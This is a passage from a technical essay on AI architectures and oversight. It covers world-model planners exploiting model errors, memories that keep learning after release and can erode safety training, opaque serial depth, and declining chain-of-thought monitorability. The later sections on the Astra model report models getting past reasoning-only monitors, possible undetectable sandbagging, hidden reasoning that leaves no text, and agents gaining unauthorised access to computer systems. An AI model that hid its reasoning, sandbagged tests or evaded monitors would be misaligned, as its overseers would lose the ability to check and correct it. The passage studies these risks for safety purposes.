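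A sense of direction fails when the route to the goal first leads away from it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that escaping from a U-shaped obstacle can take more noise, which may make the planner less stable. According to the university's announcement, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Brain-Inspired AI Uses Cognitive Maps*, the model uses much less energy than deep networks. However, the paper's path-finding comparison measures visited points and replanning time, so energy use still needs to be measured in joules to check the claim. Maass describes the work as early-stage, and the researchers do not intend it to rival large language models.

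### When the planner exploits the model's mistakes

A planner searches for the actions with the best predicted results. An action can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its result, and a wider search finds more actions of both kinds. If every plan is really worth 0 and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate among 10 plans will average 1.54. The average rises to 2.51 with 100 plans and 3.85 with 10,000, though the plans are no better. V-JEPA 2 evaluates 8,000 candidates for each action. Its errors are not independent, but more search can still make the overestimation worse.

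Training in imagination carries the same risk, since the policy gradually moves towards whatever the model overrates. For example, when a player placed a few blocks in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, the model soon added large structures that the player hadn't built. A policy trained in Oasis might learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a house.

Average prediction error on recorded data can fail to reveal that a planner is exploiting errors in its world model, because the planner may choose actions that are rare in the recordings. The most direct check is to compare predicted and actual rewards separately for ordinary actions and for the plans the planner selects. If ordinary actions have a predicted reward of 5 and earn 5, but selected plans have a predicted reward of 9 and earn 4, the planner is exploiting errors. Repeating the comparison with a wider search makes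 the result clearer, since exploitation is likely if the predicted reward keeps rising while the actual reward falls.

Some checks do not require carrying out a risky plan. Developers can train several world models separately and reject plans on which they disagree, although this misses errors that all the models share. They can also let people try tasks inside the model. Hafner and colleagues did this with Dreamer 4, and players completed 14 of 16 tasks in its model, compared with five in the larger version of Oasis. However, Dreamer 4's model keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed without reason, so a policy could exploit either fault.

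The designs in this section limit the damage in different ways. DreamerV3 keeps playing the real game, so a plan that fails becomes training data that corrects the model. That works only where a failed attempt is harmless. Dreamer 4 cannot correct itself by playing, so its training penalises the policy for moving far from human behaviour:

penalty = β × KL(policy, imitation policy), with β = 0.3

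KL measures how different the two policies' choices are. A larger β gives more protection but limits how much the policy can improve on the human players. The developers also trained the predictions on ordinary recordings, without the extra sample of successful ones, because a model trained mostly on successes will predict success too often.

V-JEPA 2's planner cannot choose movements longer than about 13 centimetres, since the training data contain few larger ones. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the model predicted that about 5 would be best. When a robot is only reaching for a position, replanning after every action corrects this error. The correction may come too late if the robot is about to close its gripper on the rim of a cup.

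Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaJEPA* that developers usually freeze a latent world model after training, so planning can fail when conditions change. They propose a model that adapts while in use. Adapting could correct errors that no fixed limit would catch, but the adapted model would differ from the one that passed the tests.

### Robots and games compared with language and code

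A world model is most useful when real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous, as they are with robots. In Minecraft, a game with precise controls, using a world model also improved on imitation. But the evidence is still narrow. V-JEPA 2 moved cups and boxes on a table, and Dreamer 4 found a diamond in fewer than one game in a hundred.

The leading agents for language and coding tasks are language models, and none of the experiments in this section tests a world model on those tasks. An agent that writes software has less need to predict what a program will do, because it can run the program and read the result, which takes little time or compute and avoids prediction errors. A capable language model may also have learned to predict the results of many actions without a separate world model.

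The choice of controls can matter more than the kind of task. Voyager, a Minecraft agent that uses a language model, obtained items about as advanced as DreamerV3's. But Voyager used a scripting system that turned high-level commands into movements, while DreamerV3 had to learn most of its movements itself. If reliable software already handles the movements, a language model may be enough to choose between them. The case for a world model is stronger when the system must learn the movements from images.

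Some computer tasks resemble robotics in that an agent cannot easily undo its actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment. A predictor that warned of such results could be valuable even if it didn't improve coding scores. A developer could test one by giving the same language model either the predictor or an equal amount of extra reasoning, then counting harmful actions and completed tasks in a copy of the real system.

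## Adding memory that keeps learning in use

Most of the components described so far keep their weights fixed after training, but a memory that keeps learning changes some weights while people use the system. In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus learns quickly and replays recent episodes during rest and sleep. The neocortex learns more slowly, taking in a little from each replay alongside existing knowledge.

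Gradual, mixed practice matters because a network that trains only on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by two weights and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it gives the correct answer, 2, for the input (1, 1). It must now learn that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training on that example alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is 0. The network now gets the new example right but gives 4 for the old input. If training alternates between the two examples, the weights settle at 3 and −1, which give both correct answers.

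Replay provides this kind of mixed practice. A large language model could in principle revisit its old training data whenever it learned something new, but that would be slow and expensive. Recent designs mostly store new information in separate weights to limit the damage to existing knowledge.

### How Titans learns while it reads

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small neural network to a language model and let its weights change as the model reads. Attention handles recent text exactly, while the memory network compresses older text into its weights. For each token vector x_t, the model takes these steps:

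1. It computes a key and a value: k_t = x_t W_K and v_t = x_t W_V.
2. The memory network M predicts the value from the key, with an error of ℓ = |M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t|².
3. The model calculates the gradient of this error, ∇ℓ, which shows how changing each weight in M would affect the error. Behrouz and colleagues call this the surprise.
4. It combines the new surprise with what remains of earlier surprise: S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ.
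5. It fades the old memory slightly and adds the change: M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t.
6. To recall something, it computes a query, q_t = x_t W_Q, and reads out M_t(q_t) without changing any weights.

η sets the momentum, θ the size of the update and α the amount of forgetting. The model computes all three for each token, which it learns to do in ordinary training. The use of surprise comes from the observation in psychology that people tend to remember events that violate their expectations. The update includes momentum because what follows a surprising event can be worth remembering even if it is not surprising itself.

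Suppose M is a single number, starting at 0, and has to link a key of 1 to a value of 1. Let η be 0.5, θ 0.25 and α 0.1. The first gradient is −2, so S and M both become 0.5. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is −1, because M is already halfway to 1. Momentum keeps S at 0.5, so M rises to 0.95, compared with 0.70 without momentum.

An ablation supports each part of this rule. The memory network without attention scored 92.7% on a long-context test. The score fell to 87.1% without momentum and 85.6% without forgetting. At 760 million parameters, the largest size tested, the best versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best earlier combination of attention with a recurrent network.

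*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) tested a small reimplementation of Titans, because Google had not published its code. In film recommendation, adding the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but a standard model without the memory reached 0.45. Titans splits its input into chunks, which lowers its accuracy, and the memory only partly makes up for the loss. The paper also tested whether the memory could learn from new articles while the rest of the model was frozen. After 50 passes, performance had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. Titans may therefore be better at remembering the text it is processing than at gaining lasting knowledge, although this test used a very small model.

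### What HOPE adds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. Memories like the one in Titans do not cure this, because what they learn is lost once the current context is removed. A standard transformer has only two speeds of memory, attention that changes with every token and feed-forward networks that never change after training. Their model, HOPE, fills the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates:

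y_t = MLP_k(… MLP_2(MLP_1(x_t)))

Block ℓ accumulates gradients over C_ℓ tokens and then updates its weights once. If one block has a C of 512 and another has a C of 2,048, the first updates four times as often. When new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it. HOPE's Titans-style memory also generates its own keys, values and learning rates, so the way it learns adapts to the text as well.

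The different speeds are loosely based on brain waves, which range from slow to fast. The paper also discusses replay but models only the earlier phase of memory formation, which happens during or soon after learning. HOPE therefore uses the idea of fast and slow stores without the process that, in the theory, transfers knowledge between them.

With 1.3 billion parameters, HOPE averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer trained on the same amount of text. Removing the multi-speed blocks lowered its reasoning score by only 0.8 points, so most of its lead over the transformer must come from other differences between the two models.

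The multi-speed blocks seem to matter more when a model has to learn several things in sequence. In one test, models studied two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other and then translated both into English. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of what it had gained. HOPE with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the scores that baseline had reached when it studied each language separately. In another test, the researchers made the feed-forward blocks of existing Llama 3 models adaptable and had the models learn new categories of text over time. These models beat ordinary Llama 3 models given the same additional training. Behrouz and colleagues do not consider catastrophic forgetting solved, since a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room for new information.

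### Later designs, and what they fail to recall

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) drops the separate key-and-value task. Its model keeps training on its usual task, predicting the next token, as it reads. After every 1,000 tokens or so, it updates feed-forward networks in the last quarter of its layers, while a second, fixed network in each of those layers protects older knowledge. With three billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of input, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But most of its advantage in prediction came early in the input and little at the end, so the result doesn't show that it made better use of distant text.

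Two designs from 2026 give existing models a memory that keeps learning in use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this without adding layers. It lets the last matrix in some of a model's feed-forward blocks change during use, and trains those matrices to store what comes next rather than the current token. If a document contains "password: tulip", a memory that links "password" to "tulip" can supply the answer when "password" appears again, whereas one that links "password" to itself is little help. The paper proves a version of this under simplified conditions and reports that the method improved a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

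Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, freeze a one-billion-parameter Llama model and limit attention in its first four layers to the current segment of text. A Titans memory supplies the rest:

output = λ × memory + (1 − λ) × local attention

A small trained gate sets λ from the current query. The added parts make up 1% of the model's parameters. On questions about long patient records, the memory raised accuracy from 14.5% to 40.8%. The baseline was the same model with limited attention and no memory, which is easy to beat because the frozen layers were never trained with limited attention. A fairer baseline would add the same number of trained weights but keep them fixed during use.

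Comparisons with full attention are more informative. The table gives success rates, as percentages, for finding specific items in a long text.

| Model | Tokens of input | Task | Learning memory | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPE | 16,000 | Find a random identifier | 24.8 | 40.8 |
| HOPE | 16,000 | Find one entry among similar ones | 14.8 | 61.4 |
| Tandon and colleagues, 3B | 128,000 | Find a pass key | 6 | 99 |
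| Tandon and colleagues, 3B | 128,000 | Find a random identifier | 3 | 64 |
| Titan-Llama, 1B | 16,000 | Find one entry among similar ones | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Titan-Llama, 1B | 32,000 | Find one entry among similar ones | 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Titan-Llama, 1B | 32,000 | Answer several queries | 34.5 | 83.5 |

A memory of fixed size has to compress what it stores, and an arbitrary string of characters doesn't compress well. Titan-Llama does best partly because all its later layers keep full attention. Its drop at 32,000 tokens may also reflect its training on inputs of at most 16,000 tokens. These memories could suit a system that needs the gist of a long text, but they are a poor choice for one that must retrieve an exact account number.

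### Notes and search as the alternative

A frozen model can also remember by writing notes or by searching stored text and copying relevant passages into its context. The main evidence that a learning memory can do better than these methods comes from BABILong, a benchmark that scatters related facts through very long documents. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans beat Llama 3.1 8B with a search system, although Llama had about 70 times as many parameters. HOPE later maintained its performance on inputs of 10 million tokens, while large models without search failed at around 128,000 to 256,000.

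However, only the small models had received further training on this benchmark. *Nested Learning* acknowledges that small models, including HOPE, can do much worse without that training. Two of the large models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are also old. A fair test would give one copy of a current model a learning memory and another copy a search tool, then train both on the task with equal compute.

An AI system can have memories that update at different speeds without changing its weights. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes agents with a medium-term store of recent prompts and responses and a long-term store of frequent or important ones, a design inspired by HOPE. The system found a match in its stores for 47.7% of 310 prompts, so it could reuse an earlier answer for nearly half of them. This figure doesn't measure whether those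 answers were good.

Stored text is much easier to oversee than changed weights. Bad notes can also change how a system behaves after release, but people can read, correct or delete a note without affecting the others. The model that uses the notes also remains the one that developers tested. Until a learning memory performs better in a fair comparison, notes and search are the safer default for facts that a system must keep.

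### Testing a system that changes after release

If a system's weights, or any other lasting internal state, change after release, the system in use is no longer the one that was tested for safety. The problem is smaller if the system resets its memory after each conversation, because every conversation starts from the tested weights. Developers can also repeat their tests after the model has read long and varied inputs, including hostile ones. If memory carries over between conversations, there is no fixed state to test, and if each user has a separate memory, each copy of the system changes differently.

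An ordinary model's behaviour also changes with its context, but a reviewer can read that context and can't read a change to millions of weights in the same way. In the 760-million-parameter version of Tandon and colleagues' model, 88 million weights, or about 12%, can change during use. Memory stored in these weights could also carry intermediate results from one token to the next without the model writing them down, which is a separate problem for monitoring.

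The experiments on Titans and HOPE test language, recall and similar abilities, but not whether a model still refuses harmful requests after its memory has changed. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning, which also uses gradients to change weights, though it usually changes more of the model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that ten adversarial examples can compromise safety training, and that even harmless instruction data can weaken it. It also describes research on "safety basins", regions where a model stays safe despite small changes to its weights, but outside which its safety suddenly collapses. A model whose weights change slowly could therefore pass every safety test until shortly before it became unsafe.

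*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) measured how a single update on 32 harmless examples affected models' safety. Llama 3.2 3B responded safely to 97.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before the update, and to between 97.3% and 98.7% afterwards, depending on the examples. Mistral 7B started at 85.2% and ended between 78.6% and 85.1%. Neither model's safety collapsed, but a memory that keeps learning would make many updates, and Mistral's losses might add up.

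The researchers then built models that passed the tests but were unstable. One version of Llama fell from 95.4% to 8.5% after a single harmless update, but stayed at 92.3% when the examples were school maths problems. They also proved that no amount of testing from the outside can guarantee how a model will behave after an update, because networks that give identical answers can respond differently to the same training.

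For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn gives the same answers with weights of 1 and 6 as with 2 and 3, so no test of their answers could distinguish the two versions before an update. Suppose each version then takes one training step towards answering 7 for an input of 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The first version's weights become 1.6 and 6.1, so it multiplies its input by 9.76. The second version's weights become 2.3 and 3.2, so it multiplies its input by 7.36.

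Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such extreme instability, and nobody yet knows whether it does. For now, the result is most relevant to an organisation that gets a model from a supplier it doesn't trust and then lets the model keep learning.

Snapshots, saved copies of the changeable weights, would let an operator restore an earlier state or examine the system as it was during an incident. At two bytes per weight, a snapshot of 88 million weights takes up only 176 megabytes, but storing one for each of a million users would take 176 terabytes. Rolling back to a snapshot discards everything the system has learned since, useful or not. It can't undo an email the system has sent, and it works only if someone notices the problem and knows roughly when it began.

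Repeated tests can detect a change, but only in behaviour that the tests cover, and their results may not hold after the system's next update. A model that updates every 1,000 tokens updates 128 times over a 128,000-token input, so asking it 500 safety questions after each update would require 64,000 answers. Testing every update is practical only if lasting updates are rare.

An operator could therefore reset the fast memory after each conversation and save any useful material as text. Once a day or once a week, it could train a copy of the model on that material, test the copy and release it only if it passes. *Continual Safety Alignment* lists several defences that could be part of this process, such as including examples of safe behaviour in the training. Like replay, this would let the model practise its old safety training while learning something new. Including such examples would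 not be enough against an attacker who can influence the material. Bakman and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past several such defences by adapting their methods.

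## Measuring how much reasoning leaves the written text

Loops, and memories stored in weights, let a model build on intermediate results without writing them down. How much this weakens oversight depends on how many dependent steps the model can complete between readable tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a measure of this number, opaque serial depth, in March 2026. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later published a version with a more exact rule for what counts as readable.

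### Counting steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues break a network down into operations that take at most two numbers each, and define its depth as the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. They don't count layers, which would be easier, because designers disagree about what one layer is and an attention layer takes more successive steps than a single multiplication. Operations that don't depend on one another can run at the same time. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because the first round adds four pairs, the second two pairs and the third one.

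A tiny network might have one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply a simple function to the result. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps, one to multiply four numbers by weights, two to add the products, and one to apply the function. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The network's depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

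Opaque serial depth applies the same count to the stretches between readable points:

opaque serial depth = maximum of depth(f_v), over all readable points v

Here f_v is the computation that produces v from the readable points before it. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the longest computation between readable points is one forward pass at full context length. Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Finding that circuit for a large network is probably impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds.

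For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound rises from 4,490 at one billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters but is only 2.6 times as deep. Longer inputs raise the bound even less, since doubling the context adds 8 to 20 steps. On this measure, ordinary growth in transformers has therefore increased their capacity for unwritten reasoning slowly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave people to judge which points are readable, and suggest two tests. One asks whether a reader can use the contents of a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, including questions chosen to be difficult. The other asks whether training directly pushed those contents to resemble human writing. Sheffield and colleagues, who wrote Redwood's version, turn the second test into a rule. A point counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

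- The model learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- It uses only tokens whose meaning comes from that training.
- Nobody has altered the model so that the tokens stand for some other kind of data.
- Training never sends an error signal back through the token as if it were a continuous quantity, since that would shape it to suit the next pass instead of a reader.

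Redwood calls the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Redwood deliberately excludes ordinary training after the first stage from the measure, even when that training makes the text hard to read. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how legible a finished model is, but a developer can calculate it from a design before training begins.

### Four designs compared

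For a standard transformer, Redwood gives a rough formula:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers (or layer applications, in a looped model), D is the length of the vectors, T is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. If D is 8,192 and T is 131,072, each layer application adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

| Design | Layer applications between readable tokens | Approximate NLS depth |
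|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, run once | 64 | 5,504 |
| 32 layers, looped twice | 64 | 5,504 |
| 32 layers, looped 16 times | 512 | 44,032 |
| 64 layers, with the final state fed into the next token, over 10,000 tokens | 640,000 | 55 million |

The first two designs are equally deep, and the third is eight times as deep. The fourth is 10,000 times as deep as the first, because each token continues the previous token's computation and none of the 10,000 steps has to pass through text. Writing tokens alongside the hidden state does not reduce this depth, since a long path through the hidden state remains. Huginn's optional setting, which starts each token from the previous token's final state, also creates a long path through the hidden state.

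The length of the longest path depends heavily on how the state is passed between tokens. A traditional recurrent layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token, so a path can go up through the layers or along the tokens, but never back down. With 64 layers and 10,000 tokens, the longest path has about 10,064 steps. If the final layer's state instead returns to the bottom layer at each new token, the longest path has 640,000 layer applications.

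A lasting memory can remove the bound. If a model can read from a memory that people can't read, compute something and write the result back, each stored item can build on all the earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the numbers of layers and tokens then imply no limit. Clearing the memory after each conversation would restore a limit, though possibly a very high one. Written notes and text communication between agents don't add to the depth, so the workspace built from prompted agents is no deeper than one of its agents.

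According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model exceeded twice that. Loops let a small model get close to 17,000. Ouro 2.6B, with 192 layer applications, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a context of 32,768 tokens, has a depth of about 14,600 by the same formula.

### What a depth figure leaves out

Depth measures how much unwritten reasoning a model has room for, but the model may be unable to use that room. As described earlier, running Ouro with eight loops instead of four makes its answers much worse, even though it doubles the depth to about 29,200.

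The figure also depends on what counts as a step. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that a model relies mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through words. He counts about 400 operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, which would allow 250 loops. Redwood's formula gives about 8,100, which allows only 12. A rule that sets a maximum depth but not a counting method could therefore be twenty times looser than intended.

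DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, looks misleadingly deep because it contains long sequences of very small calculations, which Redwood regards as a flaw in its own definition. Kimi-K3 also looks deep for its number of layers, but Redwood finds that somewhat concerning because some of its layers carry a state from token to token. If several deeply recurrent models began exchanging hidden states instead of text, people could no longer read the messages between them, but the models' combined measured depth might hardly change.

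Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), doubts that moderate limits on depth achieve much. He has asked specialists in circuit complexity, who so far agree that a bound on depth has to be very low to be useful. He calls a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". The theorems that explain why transformers need a chain of thought support his caution. They describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't establish that a model with 64 or 128 layers can't work out a particular harmful plan.

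### Testing what models can do without writing

Researchers therefore need to measure what trained models do as well as their depth. In November 2026 Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability. The first is capability without a chain of thought, which is how well a model solves problems when it has to answer at once. A model that does this well can leave more of its reasoning out of its text. The second is chain-of-thought controllability, a model's ability to steer its written reasoning. A model with more of this ability can shape more of the reasoning it does write down.

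Different factors affect the two proxies. Some architectural changes and better pretraining improved models' ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could raise controllability.

Pretraining affects how much a model can reason outside its written text, separately from architecture. Developers judge a pretrained model partly by its perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token, and they try to reduce it in every generation. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are reliably better at working without verbalising. draganover adds that architecture can raise this ability further, and gives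 Astra's reported loops as an example.

So a developer that rejects loops will still see some reasoning leave the written text as its models improve. For the same reason, comparing a new looped model with last year's ordinary one will exaggerate the effect of the loops. A fairer test would compare the looped model with an ordinary one of equal perplexity. If the looped model does better than the ordinary one when neither writes a chain of thought, the loops have an effect beyond better prediction.

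Controllability has been less predictable. In March 2026 OpenAI found that controllability was surprisingly low, rose somewhat with model size, and fell quickly with more training after the first stage. But the November study found that reinforcement learning, which is part of that later training, can increase controllability. Evidence from one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next, so an organisation should ask for results on the model it will use.

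Neither proxy shows that a model conceals anything. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. In an earlier set of tests, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A component that makes a model reach answers in fewer words gives a monitor less evidence, even if the model hides nothing.

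Evidence of declining monitorability also comes from outside OpenAI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's pre-release tests of leading models. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Researchers can express the first proxy as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate when it can't write out any reasoning. In a study of open-weight models, this horizon doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers or about every 4.2-fold increase in parameters, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis by one of the study's authors. The analysis warns that the experiments had several confounders and that the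 team is not very confident in the exact number.

The fit for layers is probably confounded, because developers rarely add layers alone. The number of parameters in a transformer is roughly proportional to its number of layers times the square of its vector length. If parameters grow 4.2-fold while layers grow 1.3-fold, the vectors must become about 1.8 times as long. Larger models also usually train on more text. The estimated effect of depth may therefore include gains that came from width and data.

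This makes it unsafe to apply the fits to loops, which add layer applications without adding parameters. Consider the two-loop model of Schwethelm and colleagues, described earlier, which stores 12 layers and applies 20. Compared with an ordinary 12-layer model, it has 1.67 times the depth, so the fit for layers predicts a time horizon 3.9 times as long:

2^(log 1.67 / log 1.3) ≈ 3.9

In prediction error, however, this model performed like an ordinary one with 1.25 times its parameters. Putting that into the fit for parameters gives

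2^(log 1.25 / log 4.2) ≈ 1.1

The second loop nearly quadruples the horizon according to one fit and lengthens it by only a tenth according to the other. The true value may lie between them. Saunshi and colleagues found that loops helped reasoning more than recall, which suggests that the lower estimate is too low. But a repeated layer applies the same weights again, so it probably adds less than a new layer would. Measuring one model's horizon at several loop counts would answer the question, which the analysis lists among the open questions about Astra.

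A longer horizon also does not make a model proportionally better at evading oversight. Joey Yudelson, who commented on a draft of the analysis, roughly estimated from the same kind of data that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its success at evading monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has a harmful side task. According to the fit for layers, that increase would lengthen the horizon more than a hundredfold.

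### The Astra case

The argument over loops became public on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. The publication compared the technique to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible. Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

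Pachocki replied within hours that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people on both sides had helped write the 2025 warning about monitorability. Greenblatt and Pachocki both coauthored that paper (Korbak et al., 2025).

Public discussion often ran together claims with very different support:

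| Claim about Astra | Support |
|---|---|
| It runs some layers several times per token | The Information reported it, without official confirmation from OpenAI |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki stated it, and outsiders can't check it because they don't know either depth |
| It uses three or four loops | One analyst guessed it from Pachocki's statement |
| Its chain of thought is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI measured it |
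| It can do much more without a chain of thought than earlier GPT models | AISI estimated it and warned of possible contamination |
| Recurrence caused the fall in monitorability | OpenAI denies it, and some outside researchers consider it possible |

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops. But he notes that Pachocki's statement would be equally true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He expects that most of Astra's improvement comes from better data and training methods. In December, draganover's post still described the loops as reported.

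The statement about depth is also imprecise, because "within a factor of two" covers everything from half of GPT-4's depth to double it. Redwood says that even doubling depth through loops would match years of ordinary growth in depth. The fit for layers, which is doubtful, implies that doubling the number of layers would make the time horizon about six times as long.

The main measurements are in OpenAI's system card (safety document) for Astra, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length. OpenAI tested monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only actions, or both, and scored each by recall, the share of misbehaviour cases it caught. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought had lower recall on Astra than on earlier models, though in some tests their recall was still almost perfect. Much of the drop came from Astra writing less reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions did better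 on Astra than on its predecessors.

Controllability, the rate at which a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, rose to 60.9% for Astra when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In some tests that gave it a reason to avoid detection, Astra got past monitors that read only its reasoning, but monitors that also saw its actions remained much more reliable. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task needs inside text about something else, but concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming on a test.

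AISI estimated that Astra could do mathematics tasks up to about 30 minutes long without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports an expected length of 5 to 9 minutes, based on Astra's general ability. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen similar problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. AISI also had little time for testing and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

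These numbers allow a rough check on Pachocki's statement. Thirty minutes is 3.3 to 6 times the expected horizon. By the fit for layers, a model would need 1.6 to 2 times as many layers to make up that difference, so a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's wouldn't rule out recurrence as the cause of the jump. The calculation doesn't show that recurrence was the cause, because the fit may not apply to loops, contamination may have inflated the 30 minutes, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep Astra's predecessors are.

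OpenAI attributes the loss of monitorability to greater intelligence. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 warning and was by then at OpenAI, said the company believed that neither architecture nor direct pressure on the chain of thought was responsible. The later finding about perplexity partly supports this explanation, since better pretraining alone would make Astra more capable without writing out its reasoning. But greater intelligence can't explain the whole loss, because the same study found that some architectural changes also have this effect.

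*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend. It suggests that recurrence may have contributed, and that the training data may now contain many descriptions of how laboratories monitor their models. It also notes that monitorability fell most in tests where a model would have a reason to conceal its reasoning, which greater capability alone would not obviously explain. Redwood says the cause is unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

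OpenAI could narrow this down by training two smaller models to the same perplexity on the same data, one with Astra's loops and one without, and comparing their monitorability. It could also run Astra with fewer loops, but any drop in performance might come from running the model outside its usual setting rather than from reducing its hidden reasoning. Outsiders can't run either experiment, and they can't easily repeat AISI's estimate because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a setting that turns off Astra's written reasoning.

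### Equal depth, or a dial

One view is that only effective depth matters. Running 32 layers twice takes the same number of dependent steps as running 64 separate layers once, so anyone who accepts the 64-layer model should accept the looped one. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing weights limits what it can compute.

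Critics can accept all of this and still object to loops. Greenblatt argues that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose number of loops OpenAI had set low and could easily raise. Making an ordinary transformer deeper means training a new one at great expense, whereas adding loops to a looped model may take only a changed setting or a small amount of further training. If a competitor gained an advantage by adding loops, a developer with a looped model would be under strong pressure to follow and would not need approval for a new architecture first.

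The evidence is mixed on whether models can make use of extra loops. Huginn could use 64 loops although it had averaged about 32 in training, whereas Ouro got worse beyond its usual four. Loopie, a much larger model than either, has only two. Extra loops take time and cache memory, which makes a rapid move to hundreds of them less likely, but nobody has published results for a frontier-scale model.

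Some recent evidence favours the critics. In *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, Titus (2026) froze the weights of a finished open model with 35 billion parameters and looped its middle 16 layers through a trained adapter of 22.8 megabytes. He reports that the model's score on a programming test rose from 48.3% to 66.7%, and that it scored 3.3 points higher on one set of competition maths problems while writing 13.9% fewer tokens. This is one developer's test of his own method, and the answers may be shorter because they were more efficient, not because reasoning moved out of the text. If others can repeat the result, though, developers could add adjustable looping to models built without it.

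A reviewer can test whether more loops improve a model by running it at higher loop counts, with and without a little further training, and measuring its accuracy and its time horizon without a chain of thought. If neither improves, equal depth is a fair basis for comparison. If either improves, the relevant depth is the highest one at which the model still gains, whatever its setting at release.

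It is much less certain how much depth would be dangerous. In the same analysis, the author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to plan reliably around its monitors, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. The author had previously thought that more would be necessary, but lowered the estimate after an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to computer systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI over several days. OpenAI's investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened, and could not have seen any reasoning that the agents did not write down.

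### Proposed limits and audits

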